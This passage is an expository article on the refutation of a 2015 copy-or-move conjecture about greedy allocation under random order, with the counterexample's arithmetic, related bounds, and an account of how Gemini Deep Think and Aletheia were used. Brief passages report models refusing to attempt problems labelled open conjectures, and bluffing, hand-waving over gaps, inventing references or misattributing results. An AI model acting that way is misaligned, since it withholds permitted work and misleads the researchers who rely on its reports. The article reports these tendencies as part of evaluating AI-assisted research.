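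Diminishing returns do not rule this out. They would if agent 2 held at least as much under Copy as under Move, but it holds x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other. Neither bundle contains the other, so submodularity gives no way to compare what e adds to them.

The chain of events depends on the overlap of 2 between x₁ and x₂. Without it, x₂ would still be worth 11 to agent 2 after x₁ arrived, and agent 2 would take x₂. A copy of e would then be worth only 5.

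A copy adds more than a move in one other case. In the order x₁, e, x₂, a copy of x₁ adds 7, while x₁ adds 5.1 if it is moved to the end. But in the same order, a copy of x₂ adds 4.1 less than the moved x₂, which outweighs the 1.9 gained on x₁. Across all six orders and three items, these are the only two of the eighteen comparisons in which the copy adds more. Luong and Mirrokni paraphrase the conjecture as the rule that copying an item is "always less valuable" than moving it. Either case would refute that stronger rule, but not the conjecture itself, which compares averages.

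### What the bonus is for

Let ε now be any number between 0 and 1 instead of 0.1. Greedy's decisions stay the same throughout that range, because agent 1 still wins every comparison that was close to a tie and still loses x₂ when agent 2 has nothing. Only the totals change:

- the residuals over the six orders add up to 122 + 6ε, and
- the right side, multiplied by six for comparison, is 120 + 18ε.

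The first number is larger exactly when 12ε < 2, so the conjecture fails for every ε strictly between 0 and 1/6. At ε = 1/6, both sides equal 20.5. As ε shrinks toward zero, the excess grows toward 1/3, or about 1.7% of the right side. A value smaller than the chosen 0.1 would give a larger violation, but 0.1 keeps the arithmetic short.

The bonus narrows the gap because the right side includes it three times and the left side only once. The last item goes to agent 1 in all six orders, so its gain always includes one bonus, and the right side counts that gain once for each of the three items. On the left, two of the three copies in each order go to agent 2, who has no bonus.

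A smaller bonus gives a larger violation, but with no bonus at all (ε = 0), the result depends on how Greedy breaks ties. Item e is then worth exactly 10 to both agents when it arrives first. If agent 1 gets it, the left side is 122/6 and the right side is 120/6, so the conjecture fails. If agent 2 gets it, Greedy makes better use of the later items. The left side drops to 114/6, the right side rises to 135/6, and the conjecture holds. It also holds if Greedy tosses a fair coin, with 118/6 on the left and 127.5/6 on the right.

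The bonus ensures that every decision Greedy makes has a unique best choice. Without it, someone could have defended the conjecture by specifying a convenient rule for ties. The other near-ties, in which the last item adds 5.1 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, don't matter, because giving that item to the other agent would leave the residuals at the same total when ε = 0.

### Smaller and larger instances

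Woodruff and colleagues describe three items and two agents as the minimal non-trivial size without proving it, but the claim is correct. The earlier argument about two items shows that a counterexample needs at least three. It also needs a second agent, because a lone agent would receive every item, so every copy would be a duplicate and the left side would be zero.

Adding items that nobody values, or agents who value nothing, leaves both sides unchanged. The conjecture therefore fails for every number of items from three upward and every number of agents from two upward.

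The violation persists in large instances even when every item and agent matters, unlike in the padded version, where only three items matter. Combining 100 independent copies of the original instance gives 300 items and 200 agents. Each copy has its own three items and two agents, and no agent cares about another copy's items. The left side is about 2,043 and the right side is 2,030, so the excess is still 0.7%.

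The counterexample still works after small changes to its value table. Luong and Mirrokni call it "highly specific", which fairly describes the table but could make the counterexample sound more delicate than it is. Suppose every nonzero entry changes by up to 0.01 in either direction, while both valuations remain monotone and submodular. A marginal gain is the difference of two entries, so it changes by at most 0.02. The difference between two gains then changes by at most 0.04, which is too little to alter any of Greedy's decisions, because the closest have margins of 0.1. Each side of the conjectured inequality involves three gains, so it changes by at most 0.06. Together, these changes can narrow the gap of 0.133 by at most 0.12, so the inequality still fails.

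### Greedy does well on the counterexample

Of the eight ways to divide three items between two agents, the best gives x₁ and x₂ to agent 1 and e to agent 2, for a welfare of 20.2 + 10 = 30.2. Greedy finds this assignment when the items arrive in the order x₁, e, x₂. It reaches 27.2 when the order is e, x₁, x₂, and 26.2, almost 87% of the optimum, in each of the other four orders. Its average over all six orders is 162.2/6, or about 27.03, which is 89.5% of the optimum.

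This is far above the ratio of 0.567 that Korula and colleagues hoped to derive from the conjecture. The instance violates the inequality, but it is not a hard case for Greedy. Even the order responsible for the violation produces the second-highest welfare of the six.

The two things can differ because residuals measure missed welfare very loosely. Their total is never less than Greedy's shortfall, but it can be much larger. Each residual is the value one copy would add without the other copies, and a copy can add value even when Greedy has assigned the original perfectly. In the order x₁, e, x₂, Greedy misses no welfare, yet the residuals add up to 18.1. Averaged over the six orders, the shortfall is about 3.17 and the total residual is 20.43.

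The simplest derivation of a better ratio, described earlier, used the conjecture only to show that n times the last item's expected gain is at least the shortfall. That condition holds in the counterexample, where the first quantity is 20.3 and the second is 3.17, but the stronger statement about residuals fails.

A small change to the instance separates the two completely. Leave agent 1 exactly as it is, bonus included, and give agent 2 these values instead:

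| Bundle | Agent 2, new values |
|---|---|
| e | 10 |
| x₁ | 10 |
| x₂ | 15 |
| any two items | 20 |
| all three | 25 |

This is again a coverage function. There are five groups in a row, each with 5 customers. Item e reaches the first two groups, x₁ the last two, and x₂ the middle three.

If x₂ comes last, greedy now gives whichever of e and x₁ arrived first to agent 1 and the other to agent 2. It then gives x₂ to agent 1, where it adds 10.1, because it would add only 10 for agent 2. The copies add 10, 10 and 5.1, for a total of 25.1. If x₂ comes first or second, greedy gives it to agent 2, where it adds 15 rather than 10.1, and gives both of the other items to agent 1. The copies then add 5, 5 and 10.1, for a total of 20.1, as before.

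Two orders have the larger total and four have the smaller, so the left side is 130.6/6, or about 21.77. The items still add 5.1, 5.1 and 10.1 when they come last, so the right side is still 20.3. The violation has grown from 0.7% to about 7%.

Greedy's welfare is 30.2 in all six orders. The sum is 20.2 + 10 when x₂ comes last and 15.2 + 15 otherwise. No assignment does better, since giving agent 1 a single item yields 30.1 and giving everything to one agent yields at most 25.3. The copy-or-move inequality fails by a wider margin on this instance than in the published example, even though Greedy reaches the optimum every time.

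## What the refutation leaves standing about the greedy rule

The counterexample shows that the copy-or-move inequality is false, so nobody can use that inequality to prove a ratio of 0.567. The counterexample does not show that Greedy's ratio is below 0.567. Showing that would require an instance on which Greedy averages less than 56.7% of the optimum, and Greedy averages almost 90% on the published counterexample. Woodruff and colleagues likewise call the proposed route to 0.567 invalid and the tightest possible bound an open challenge.

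The proved guarantees for the greedy rule never relied on the conjecture, so the 2015 paper's guarantee of 0.5052 still stands, as does a slightly better one from 2018.

### How a shorter proof reached 0.5096

Buchbinder and colleagues raised the guarantee to 0.5096. They start from the curve t − t²/2, which gives Greedy at least 0.4712 of the optimum after 76% of the items. To beat one half, they then need to show that the last 24% add more than 0.0288.

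Let ρ be Greedy's true ratio, whatever it may be, and set the optimum to 1.

- Take the first 60% of the items and give each one twice, to the agent Greedy chose and to the agent who gets it in the optimum. This double assignment falls short of the optimum by at most what the other 40%, placed optimally, would still add. Greedy faces those remaining items as a smaller instance of the same problem, so it collects at least ρ times that amount. If g is Greedy's expected gain from the last 40%, the double assignment is worth at least 1 − g/ρ on average.
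- Under random order, the first 60% and the last 60% are interchangeable. So the last 60% must also have some assignment C which, combined with the optimal one, is worth at least 1 − g/ρ on average.
- The last 24% of the queue is a random two fifths of that last 60%. By submodularity, a random two fifths of C adds on average at least two fifths of what all of C would add. Some of this value is still available to Greedy at the end, unless Greedy has already collected it.

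Write W(t) for the expected welfare after a share t of the items. Working through these steps gives

gain from the last 24% ≥ 1 − (2 + 0.4/ρ)·W(1) + 0.4·W(0.4) + (0.4/ρ)·W(0.6).

The simple curve guarantees W(0.4) ≥ 0.32 and W(0.6) ≥ 0.42. If ρ were one half and Greedy got exactly half the optimum on some instance, the right side would be 1 − 1.4 + 0.128 + 0.336 = 0.064. Greedy would then finish with at least 0.4712 + 0.064 = 0.5352, contradicting the assumption that it got exactly half. The contradiction disappears only once ρ reaches about 0.5096.

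The proof does not use the idea that a copied item adds less than a moved one. It also does not use the fact that each agent has a separate valuation, so it applies to a more general problem than assigning items to agents.

### A lower ceiling for menus

The wider problem is the one described earlier, in which menus arrive in random order and Greedy picks one option from each. The rule "at most one option from each menu" is called a partition matroid constraint, and the menus are its parts.

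This generality has proved useful. In *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities*, Chawla and Dang (2026) apply the analysis to an auction problem in which each buyer's menu consists of possible bundles. Bei and colleagues apply it to reusable resources such as rental cars, where each car's menu consists of the schedules it could serve.

For menus, though, Greedy cannot reach 1 − 1/e. The earlier three-menu instance, with an optimum of 12 and greedy gains of 4, 2 and 1, shows why. Each menu has a good option, which covers four points that no other menu's good option covers, and a harmful option, which covers two of the four points from each of the other menus' good options. Both add 4 at the start, and Greedy takes the harmful one if it breaks ties badly. The next menu's good option then adds only 2, and another harmful option ties with it. The last menu adds 1. Greedy ends with 7/12 of the optimum,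 about 0.583, whatever order the menus arrive in.

Buchbinder and colleagues' preprint contains a larger instance of the same kind, with four menus of eight options each. The four good options are worth 66 each, so the optimum is 264. Greedy gains 66, 44, 28 and 14, for a total of 152, or 19/33 of the optimum (about 0.576). The journal version lowers this upper bound on greedy's ratio to 0.574. Small changes to the values can force greedy's bad choices without relying on ties, and they barely change the bound.

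These ceilings do not apply to the welfare problem, because a bad menu instance need not correspond to any set of agents. Guarantees for menus do carry over to welfare, since every welfare instance is also a menu instance with the agents as options.

The three-menu instance cannot be a welfare instance. In a welfare instance, each agent's value depends only on its own bundle, so two options can overlap only if they give items to the same agent. The three-menu instance has menus x, y and z. The spoiler in x overlaps with the good options in y and z, so all three would have to give items to the same agent. The spoiler in y overlaps with the good options in x and z, so these would have to give items to that agent too. The good option and the spoiler in x would then both give x to that agent, which is impossible because they have different effects.

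Buchbinder and colleagues leave open whether Greedy reaches 1 − 1/e for welfare. But their upper bound of 0.574 for menus also applies to what can be proved for welfare without using the agents' separate valuations, because such a proof would hold for menus too. That bound is only just above the 0.567 that Korula and colleagues hoped for.

### The menu version of the conjecture was untenable by 2018

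The three-menu instance violates the menu counterpart of the copy-or-move conjecture. In that counterpart, a copy of a whole menu arrives at the end, and Greedy may choose a different option from the copy than it chose from the original. The ceiling on Greedy's ratio also rules out the counterpart.

For items, the conjecture implied a ratio of at least 1 − 1/e. Each step of that derivation also works for menus, although Buchbinder and colleagues' paper does not make this argument:

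- **Shortfall.** After i menus, add the optimal option from every menu to Greedy's selection. The result is worth at least the optimum, by monotonicity. By submodularity, the separate gains from these options sum to at least the shortfall, and the best option in each menu gains at least as much as the optimal one.
- **Falling gains.** A menu that moves one place back faces everything Greedy had selected before, plus one more option, so the swapping argument still shows that expected gains never increase along the queue.
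- **Menus still to come.** The next arrival is a random one of them, and Greedy takes its best option. Their best gains therefore sum to n − i times the next expected gain.
- **Menus already seen.** The first i menus came in random order, so they form a smaller menu instance. The menu conjecture would limit the gains from their copies to i times the latest expected gain.
- **Padding.** Menus with one worthless option each can serve as padding, which lets n grow without limit.

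No step of the argument requires the value to split among agents. If the menu conjecture were true, Greedy's ratio for menus would be at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), but the preprint had already shown that it is at most 0.576. With four menus, the contradiction appears even without padding, because the bound 1 − (1 + 1/n)⁻ⁿ is then 0.590, which is still above 0.576.

The four-menu instance also allows a direct check of the inequality. After Greedy finishes, copies of the menus would add 51, 33, 28 and 14, a total of 126. The last menu always adds 14, so the other side is only 4 × 14 = 56.

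This did not refute Conjecture 15 itself. For welfare, the same derivation also gives a ratio of 1 − 1/e, but no known instance rules that ratio out. Conjecture 15 could still have been true if separate valuations made enough difference, but the 2026 counterexample shows that they do not.

### Would a weaker inequality survive?

As noted earlier, the conjecture remains false when restricted to second-order supermodular valuations. It also fails for a narrower class that Korula and colleagues call second-order modular, because the counterexample's valuations belong to that class. In this class, the amount by which some items reduce another item's marginal gain does not depend on what else the agent holds. For agent 2, for example, x₂ lowers the gain from e by 5 whether or not the agent already has x₁. The same holds for every other combination, because no customer in the advertising version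 sees all three slots.

Another way is to allow a constant factor K and require only that

expected total residual ≤ K·n·wₙ.

The published instance has a ratio of 122.6 to 121.8, so it rules out only values of K below about 1.007. Shrinking agent 1's bonus toward zero raises this threshold to 61/60, or about 1.017.

A simpler instance, which is not in the paper, rules out much more. It uses the same items e, x₁ and x₂, which are now ad slots, and each agent is an advertiser with two customers. A bundle's value to an agent is the number of that agent's customers who see at least one slot in it.

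| Agent | One customer sees | The other customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e and x₁ | x₂ only |
| 2 | e and x₂ | x₁ and x₂ |

Suppose ties go to agent 1. If x₂ comes last, agent 1 gets whichever of e and x₁ arrived first, and agent 2 gets the other. Item x₂ would then reach one new customer for either agent, so it goes to agent 1. A second copy of either of agent 1's two items would add 1 for agent 2, while a second copy of agent 2's item would add nothing, so the total residual is 2.

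In the other four orders, agent 2 takes x₂ and reaches both of its customers, and agent 1 gets e and x₁. Only a copy of x₂ would add anything, and it would add 1. The left side of the conjecture is therefore (2 × 2 + 4 × 1)/6 = 4/3.

The right side is 1, because e and x₁ each add nothing when they come last and x₂ adds 1. The violation is 33%, so K must be at least 4/3. A tiny bonus for agent 1 would remove the dependence on ties and barely change these numbers. Greedy reaches three customers in every order, which is the most any assignment can reach.

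Even so, a version with a larger K would be valuable. The earlier derivation compared the shortfall after i items with n·wᵢ. With the factor K, the comparison becomes

1 − Wᵢ ≤ (n − i + K·i)·wᵢ.

For large n, the best approach is to follow the simple curve until a share τ = 2(K − 1)/(2K − 1) of the items has arrived, and to use the new inequality from then on. Greedy's final shortfall is then at most

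(1 − τ + τ²/2) · ((1 + (K − 1)τ)/K)^(1/(K − 1)).

| K | Ratio this would prove for Greedy |
|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.582 |
| 1.5 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 0.516 |
| 3.8 | 0.5097 |

An inequality with K = 1.5 would give almost the full 0.567 that was hoped for, and any K up to 3.8 would improve on 0.5096. It seems to be an open question whether the inequality holds for any constant. A proof for K below 2.25 would again have to use the agents' separate valuations, because the four-menu instance has a ratio of 126/56 = 2.25.

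A third possibility is to drop the residuals and require only that n·wₙ be at least Greedy's expected shortfall. As shown earlier, this alone would imply a ratio of about 0.586. It fails for menus, since in the four-menu instance the shortfall is 112 and n·wₙ is only 56. It holds easily in the published counterexample, but that is a weak test because Greedy's shortfall there is so small.

*On the Greedy Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions with a Random Order* (Dobzinski and Mor, 2015) gives an instance that is a somewhat harder test. It has one central slot and a long row of ordinary slots. Each of agent 1's customers sees the central slot and one ordinary slot. The customers of agents 2 and 3 each see two neighboring slots in the row, and the pairs alternate between the two agents. If ties go to the lower-numbered agent, Greedy gets only 177/240 of the optimum, or about 0.74. Its shortfall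 is about 0.525 per item. An ordinary slot that arrives last adds 1 unless all its customers have already been reached, which happens with probability 1/8, so n·wₙ is about 0.875 per item. The weaker inequality holds here too, though an instance on which Greedy does much worse could still violate it.

### Greedy's ratio at the end of 2026

Greedy is known to do better than 0.567 for some valuations. Dobzinski and Mor prove a ratio of at least 4/7, or about 0.571, when every customer sees exactly two slots, a case they describe as vertex cover functions. The published counterexample is outside this class because some of its customers see only one slot. Klimm and Knaack also cite Goel and Mehta's result that Greedy achieves 1 − 1/e for AdWords in random order, assuming bids are small compared with budgets.

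The two ceilings of 0.632 depend on assumptions about computational hardness, while the other two ceilings come from explicit instances.

| Problem in random order | Greedy's ratio is at least | Greedy's ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, any monotone submodular valuations | 0.5096 | 0.632 |
| Welfare, second-order supermodular valuations | 0.5120 | 0.632 |
| Welfare, vertex cover valuations | 0.571 | 0.7375 |
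| Menus | 0.5096 | 0.574 |

The newest of these numbers is the 0.5120 that Bei and colleagues proved in October 2026. They disclose that generative AI, chiefly GPT 5.6 and GPT 6, helped with much of the mathematics and writing. Their proof refines the 2015 argument about the two halves of the queue. They cut the queue after about 42% of the items and imagine running Greedy from scratch on the rest, which would destroy a certain amount of the early items' potential. The real run has already destroyed some of that amount, but the late items can still destroy what remains, which sets a minimum on the welfare they add. Korula and colleagues used a similar comparison, but Bei and colleagues also track how the remaining potential shrinks with each arrival, which raises the bound by about 0.0016.

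The general guarantee is unchanged. Bei and colleagues still cite 0.5096 for arbitrary submodular valuations, eight years after a preprint introduced it. The true ratio is between 0.5096 and 0.632, and 0.567 is close to the middle of that range.

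## How the counterexample was found: the system, the prompt and the checks

According to Woodruff and colleagues, a researcher gave an internal version of Gemini Deep Think the 2015 paper, including the conjecture and the definitions behind it. The researcher asked the model to "improve the paper by identifying and solving an open question from it", without specifying which one. The researcher also added standard instructions telling the model to be rigorous and check its answers thoroughly. Woodruff and colleagues used these instructions throughout their project but do not print them. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning that it contained no worked examples, and the researcher sent no follow-up messages.

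The model returned a complete refutation in one output. The researchers then checked the arithmetic themselves. On this account, the work divides as follows.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the 2015 paper | Researchers |
| Writing the request and the text about rigor | Researchers |
| Choosing the conjecture from the paper | Model |
| Deciding to refute it instead of proving it | Model |
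| Choosing the number of items and agents, and all the values | Model |
| Checking submodularity and computing both sides | Model |
| Rechecking the arithmetic | Researchers |

### Choosing the question

The conjecture was a good choice because the other open questions about the greedy rule look harder. Korula and colleagues end the December 2017 version of their paper by suggesting that future work improve the proved ratios, find out whether Greedy reaches 1 − 1/e, and identify which problems become easier for the new classes of valuations they had defined. Improving a ratio requires a new proof. An explicit instance could show that Greedy falls short of 1 − 1/e, but nobody has published one.

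The copy-or-move conjecture is not on that list. Woodruff and colleagues place it in Section 5 of the 2015 paper, but Section 5 of the 2017 version contains the conclusions and the three directions above, so the researcher probably gave the model the 2015 conference version.

The wording of the request may have helped. Woodruff and colleagues warn that models tend to support whatever hypothesis a prompt contains, and that a model asked to prove a false conjecture will often cover the gaps with confident hand-waving. They recommend asking the model to "prove or refute" a statement, which Luong and Mirrokni call balanced prompting. The request here did not ask for a proof, but it slightly encouraged one, since the obvious way to improve the paper would have been to prove the conjecture.

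They also warn that when the model is given the source paper, it sometimes identifies a statement as an open conjecture and refuses to try it. Their workaround is to remove the paper and supply only the definitions and the statement. Here the researcher supplied the whole paper and openly asked for an unsolved question, but the model did not refuse.

### What were the "initial search parameters"?

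Woodruff and colleagues write that the human researchers "defined the initial search parameters", which fits badly with the rest of the account. They don't explain what these parameters were.

The "search parameters" may mean the choice of paper and the wording of the prompt, or technical settings such as how many lines of reasoning the system should explore. Neither would have given the model any mathematical help. But in a search for a counterexample, the term could also mean the size of the instance. Telling the model to try three items and two agents would have been a real hint, because it would have suggested both that the conjecture was false and where to look.

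That last reading contradicts the statement a few lines later that the model "independently selected" those dimensions. It also doesn't match the printed request, which contains no mention of counterexamples. The harmless readings are more likely, but only the transcript could show which reading is correct.

The wording is loose in other places too. Woodruff and colleagues write that the model chose a "counterexample" and refuted it, but they must mean the conjecture. They describe the bonus ε as necessary to break the inequality strictly, but it actually serves to remove ties. They say the model refuted this conjecture "autonomously", yet they write in their conclusion, about the case studies in general, that "these successes were not achieved autonomously". Careless drafting seems a better explanation for this than undisclosed help.

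### The model behind the single output

In Deep Think mode, Gemini works on several lines of argument in parallel before it answers. Woodruff and colleagues say their internal version has extra reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They say it also runs a long chain of verification calls to check candidate answers before returning one. Luong and Mirrokni outline the general process as a wide exploration of possible solutions, followed by a filter, deeper reasoning, and a "long tail of automated + human verification".

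A "single output" is therefore one answer as the user sees it. The system may have tried and dropped many ideas first, and how many depends on the computing power allotted to the run. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who introduced Aletheia in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that as they increased Deep Think's computing power by orders of magnitude, its accuracy on Olympiad-style problems rose substantially before leveling off. The January 2026 version reached the same score as the July 2025 version with only about a hundredth of the computing power.

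Woodruff and colleagues do not say how much computing power it took to find the counterexample. The run could have been small enough for anyone to repeat, or very large.

### What Google has not published

Several other details are missing from the account:

- the model's raw output, and any record of the reasoning that led to it;
- the text about rigor;
- how many times the researchers ran the request on this paper;
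- which other papers they tried it on, and with what results;
- the exact version of the model, and whether it could search the web or run code.

Other prompts in the same paper suggest what the text about rigor might contain. For a proof about networks of classifiers, the researchers told Gemini that a rigorous partial result is far better than a flawed complete proof, and to stop and report any gap. For a review of a cryptography preprint, they made the model criticize and rewrite its review twice. It is unclear whether the prompt for the conjecture included similar instructions.

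Without the reasoning, nobody outside Google can tell how the model arrived at its values, but the size of the search the problem required can be estimated. The simpler instance described earlier, with two customers per advertiser, also violates the inequality if ties go to agent 1. With three ad slots, each customer can see any of seven non-empty sets of slots, so there are 28 different advertisers with two customers each and 28 × 28 = 784 ordered pairs of advertisers. Trying all six arrival orders for every pair means running Greedy 4,704 times, which takes a laptop less than a second. The published values are more elaborate and look more like a deliberate construction than the first hit of an exhaustive search, though this is only a guess.

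The number of attempts matters most for judging what the model can do. If a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A request that works only 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The researchers could also have spotted the success easily, because a counterexample is easy to check. Since nothing in the request is specific to online algorithms, they could have used it unchanged on a whole folder of papers. There is no evidence that they did this, but the account doesn't rule it out. The Decoder's report that the model disproved the conjecture "in a single run" describes the run that worked.

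Some of the researchers behind the Gemini paper, including Woodruff, Mirrokni and Adel Javanmard, took up this problem later that month in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Google DeepMind's attempt at FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. The researchers warn that letting experts pick the best of several attempts gives a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability. They disclose that they ran two versions of Aletheia on every question and then used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution. They also list each version's failures and publish the prompts and outputs.

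Their paper also mentions a solution to one FirstProof question that two people obtained from the public version of Deep Think. It calls this effort "not strictly autonomous" because the two sampled several outputs and combined the best ones. By the same standard, the counterexample was found "autonomously" only if nobody had to pick it out from many failed attempts.

Feng and colleagues, of Google's Aletheia team, had already proposed a minimum standard for documentation, which is to publish the most important raw prompts and outputs whenever AI makes an essential contribution to a result. For three of their own papers they also provide a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of what the humans asked and what the AI contributed at each step. For the counterexample, Google has published the main request and a finished write-up, which falls short of that standard. Researchers outside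 Google have raised similar concerns. In June 2026, sixteen researchers from fifteen universities issued the Leiden Declaration, which calls for safeguards on transparency, attribution and peer review, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

### Why the refutation needs little trust

The missing details affect what one can conclude about the model. They don't affect whether the conjecture is false.

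The counterexample has only 14 nonzero values, whereas a proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every possible number of items and agents and every submodular valuation. Checking submodularity takes 24 comparisons between marginal gains, and the two sides of the inequality depend on 18 greedy decisions and 18 residuals. The values refute the conjecture regardless of how the model found them or whether its reasoning was sound.

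Long proofs are harder to check, because a single bad step can invalidate the argument and a reader can easily miss it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July 2026 that language models tended to bridge gaps in long arguments with plausible-sounding filler. Unlike a human author, a model doesn't risk its reputation by doing this.

Woodruff and colleagues ran into the same problem in their work on networks of classifiers. Gemini wrote a long proof that was wrong and relied on a major new assumption. The researchers got it to produce a better version, which they believed was correct. As a precaution, they asked it to look for flaws, and it found an error they had all missed. By contrast, anyone who redid the sums in the counterexample's table would have found any error in it.

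How a counterexample was found matters little to whether mathematicians accept it, as a more famous case shows. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Alpöge's counterexample is a map short enough to fit in one social media post. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, this made it easy for other mathematicians to verify, even though the details of his prompts were not yet public. Buzzard told Roytburg that by the time he woke up the next morning, someone had already checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

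The copy-or-move counterexample has had less outside attention. Woodruff and colleagues report two checks. The researchers carried out one, and the other, which they call "automated verification", was the model's own calculation in the same output. They mention no separately run program, although for a physics problem in the same paper the model wrote code to test its formulas and received the error messages. They also name no outside expert who examined the counterexample. For the cryptography preprint, by contrast, they asked two specialists, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, to confirm the flaw the model had reported.

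No Lean proof of the refutation seems to have appeared. Writing one should be easy, since it requires only a finite list of sums and comparisons. A program of about twenty lines can also check the refutation. It goes through the six orders, gives each item to the agent with the larger gain, and adds up the residuals and the final gains. Working in tenths keeps every number whole, and the totals match the published ones.

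Checking the arithmetic does not show that Woodruff and colleagues restated the conjecture correctly. This is a reasonable worry with AI-generated mathematics, because Feng and colleagues found that when a question is open to interpretation, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see that nobody intended it. A counterexample to a subtly different inequality could be correct without refuting the conjecture. But the two researchers who wrote up the refutation had helped formulate the original conjecture, so they were well placed to notice a misreading.

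### Aletheia's loop

Aletheia, whose name is the Greek word for truth, is an agent in the sense that it calls a language model many times, with each call doing a particular job. Feng and colleagues divide the work among three components:

1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier examines it. If the solution is correct, Aletheia returns it as the final answer.
3. If the solution needs only minor fixes, the Reviser makes them and sends the new version back to the Verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again.

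The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia can report that it found no solution, which saves users from reading a bad one. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose, whereas earlier Google systems such as AlphaProof wrote their proofs in a formal language.

A separate Verifier helps even though the same underlying model writes and checks the solution. Feng and colleagues found that the model detects mistakes in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. They suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer, or that the long chain of reasoning behind a wrong answer may make that answer look more likely than it would on its own.

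Aletheia also uses Google Search and a web browser. Without them, the model often invented references. In one example, it based a proof about knots on a theorem from a paper that does not exist. After it was trained to use these tools, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes attributed results to them that they do not contain. Access to the programming language Python further reduced calculation errors, but only slightly. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini was already good at calculation, and the correct arithmetic in the copy-or-move counterexample is consistent with that.

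### How Aletheia got the credit

Google announced the Aletheia paper and the Gemini paper together in a blog post on February 11, 2026. In the post, Luong and Mirrokni present Aletheia in a section on pure mathematics. They discuss the conjecture in a later section, on physics and computer science, as one of the highlights of the paper by Woodruff and colleagues. They write that "Gemini" constructed the counterexample and refer readers to Section 3.1 of that paper.

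The post also includes a table of Aletheia's results, sorted by mathematical significance and by how much the AI contributed. Its nine results include four Erdős problems and a calculation in arithmetic geometry, but not the copy-or-move conjecture. The conjecture's absence proves little by itself, because Luong and Mirrokni explain that they did not apply the classification to the computer science results.

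The papers provide better evidence. Woodruff and colleagues call the Aletheia work concurrent and independent, and Feng and colleagues cite the Gemini paper only as related work. The two author lists in Google's post share no names. Feng and colleagues revised their paper twice, most recently on March 6, 2026, and the abstract of that version still does not list the conjecture among Aletheia's milestones.

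Google's researchers distinguish between "Gemini Deep Think" and Aletheia. The interaction card for a paper on independent sets in networks credits Deep Think with one inequality and Aletheia with the outline of a harder extension. Another card credits Aletheia with solving an Erdős problem and Deep Think with suggesting a generalization. If Aletheia had produced the copy-or-move counterexample, someone at Google would probably have said so.

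The credit to Aletheia appears in the opening sentence of The Decoder's article, which says that Aletheia wrote a math paper on its own, disproved a ten-year-old conjecture and caught an error that cryptography experts had missed. Only the math paper was Aletheia's work. The other two results come from Woodruff and colleagues, who attribute the cryptography finding to "a Google-internal LLM" working with a special self-correction prompt. The article later presents both results as examples from Google DeepMind's "second paper" and attributes them only to "the model". The body of the article is therefore compatible with Google's account, but a reader who stopped after the opening would credit both results to the wrong system.

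The mistake was easy to make because Google announced both projects in one post. Luong and Mirrokni, who led the overall research directions of the joint effort, write that the Gemini paper "builds on similar agentic reasoning ideas". The Gemini paper's acknowledgments list 15 of the Aletheia paper's 28 authors as members of the Deep Think team. By the time of the FirstProof experiment, researchers from both projects were working on Aletheia together.

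Both systems rely on advanced versions of Deep Think, which explore several ideas in parallel, and both check candidate solutions before answering. Aletheia adds the separate Verifier and Reviser, and web search. Woodruff and colleagues do not describe any of these additions in their account of the counterexample.

There is also no reason to think that the discovery required what Aletheia adds to Deep Think. Feng and colleagues tested Deep Think by itself on 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Using the same base model and about twice as much computing power per problem as Aletheia, it answered eight correctly. It did worse on the arithmetic geometry calculation, where it failed on all three prompts that Aletheia had solved. Aletheia therefore has an advantage on some research problems, but readers cannot use its published success rates to infer the unreported number of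 attempts behind the copy-or-move counterexample.

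## What the conjecture's authors did and said, 2015 to 2026

Korula, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam proposed the conjecture in 2015, then hardly mentioned it in their published accounts of the problem until 2026, when two of them wrote up its refutation.

### One sentence in an abstract

Korula and colleagues published their paper in June 2015 in the proceedings of STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science. They mention "a natural conjecture" at the end of the abstract's summary of results. If true, it would raise Greedy's ratio to at least 0.567.

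In December 2017 Korula and colleagues posted a full version of the paper. Its abstract omits the sentence about the conjecture but otherwise differs from the earlier one only in its reference numbers and one small clarification. The abstract of the 2018 journal version doesn't mention the conjecture either. Korula and colleagues give no reason for the omission.

The 2017 version's list of open problems also omits the conjecture. Korula and colleagues suggest "a more careful analysis" to get better ratios, not a proof of the conjecture. They would have welcomed a negative answer to the question of whether Greedy reaches 1 − 1/e when items arrive in random order. Greedy does reach that ratio when each item is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so a negative answer would have been one of the first proofs that random order is harder than independent draws.

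As derived earlier, the conjecture implies a ratio of 1 − 1/e, so any instance on which Greedy falls short of that ratio would also have refuted the conjecture. Korula and colleagues don't mention this, and their figure of 0.567 suggests that they hadn't noticed it, at least in 2015.

Korula and colleagues also say in the 2015 paper that gain linearizing, their method of tracking each item's potential, may be useful for other problems. Their example is a second STOC 2015 paper, in which Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam study submodular maximization on distributed systems.

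### Refuted by two of its proposers

The refutation is in Section 3.1 of the paper by Woodruff and colleagues, which Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni wrote. Korula is not among the paper's authors. According to a footnote, each section's authors are responsible only for the correctness of their own section, so only Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni are responsible for the correctness of the refutation.

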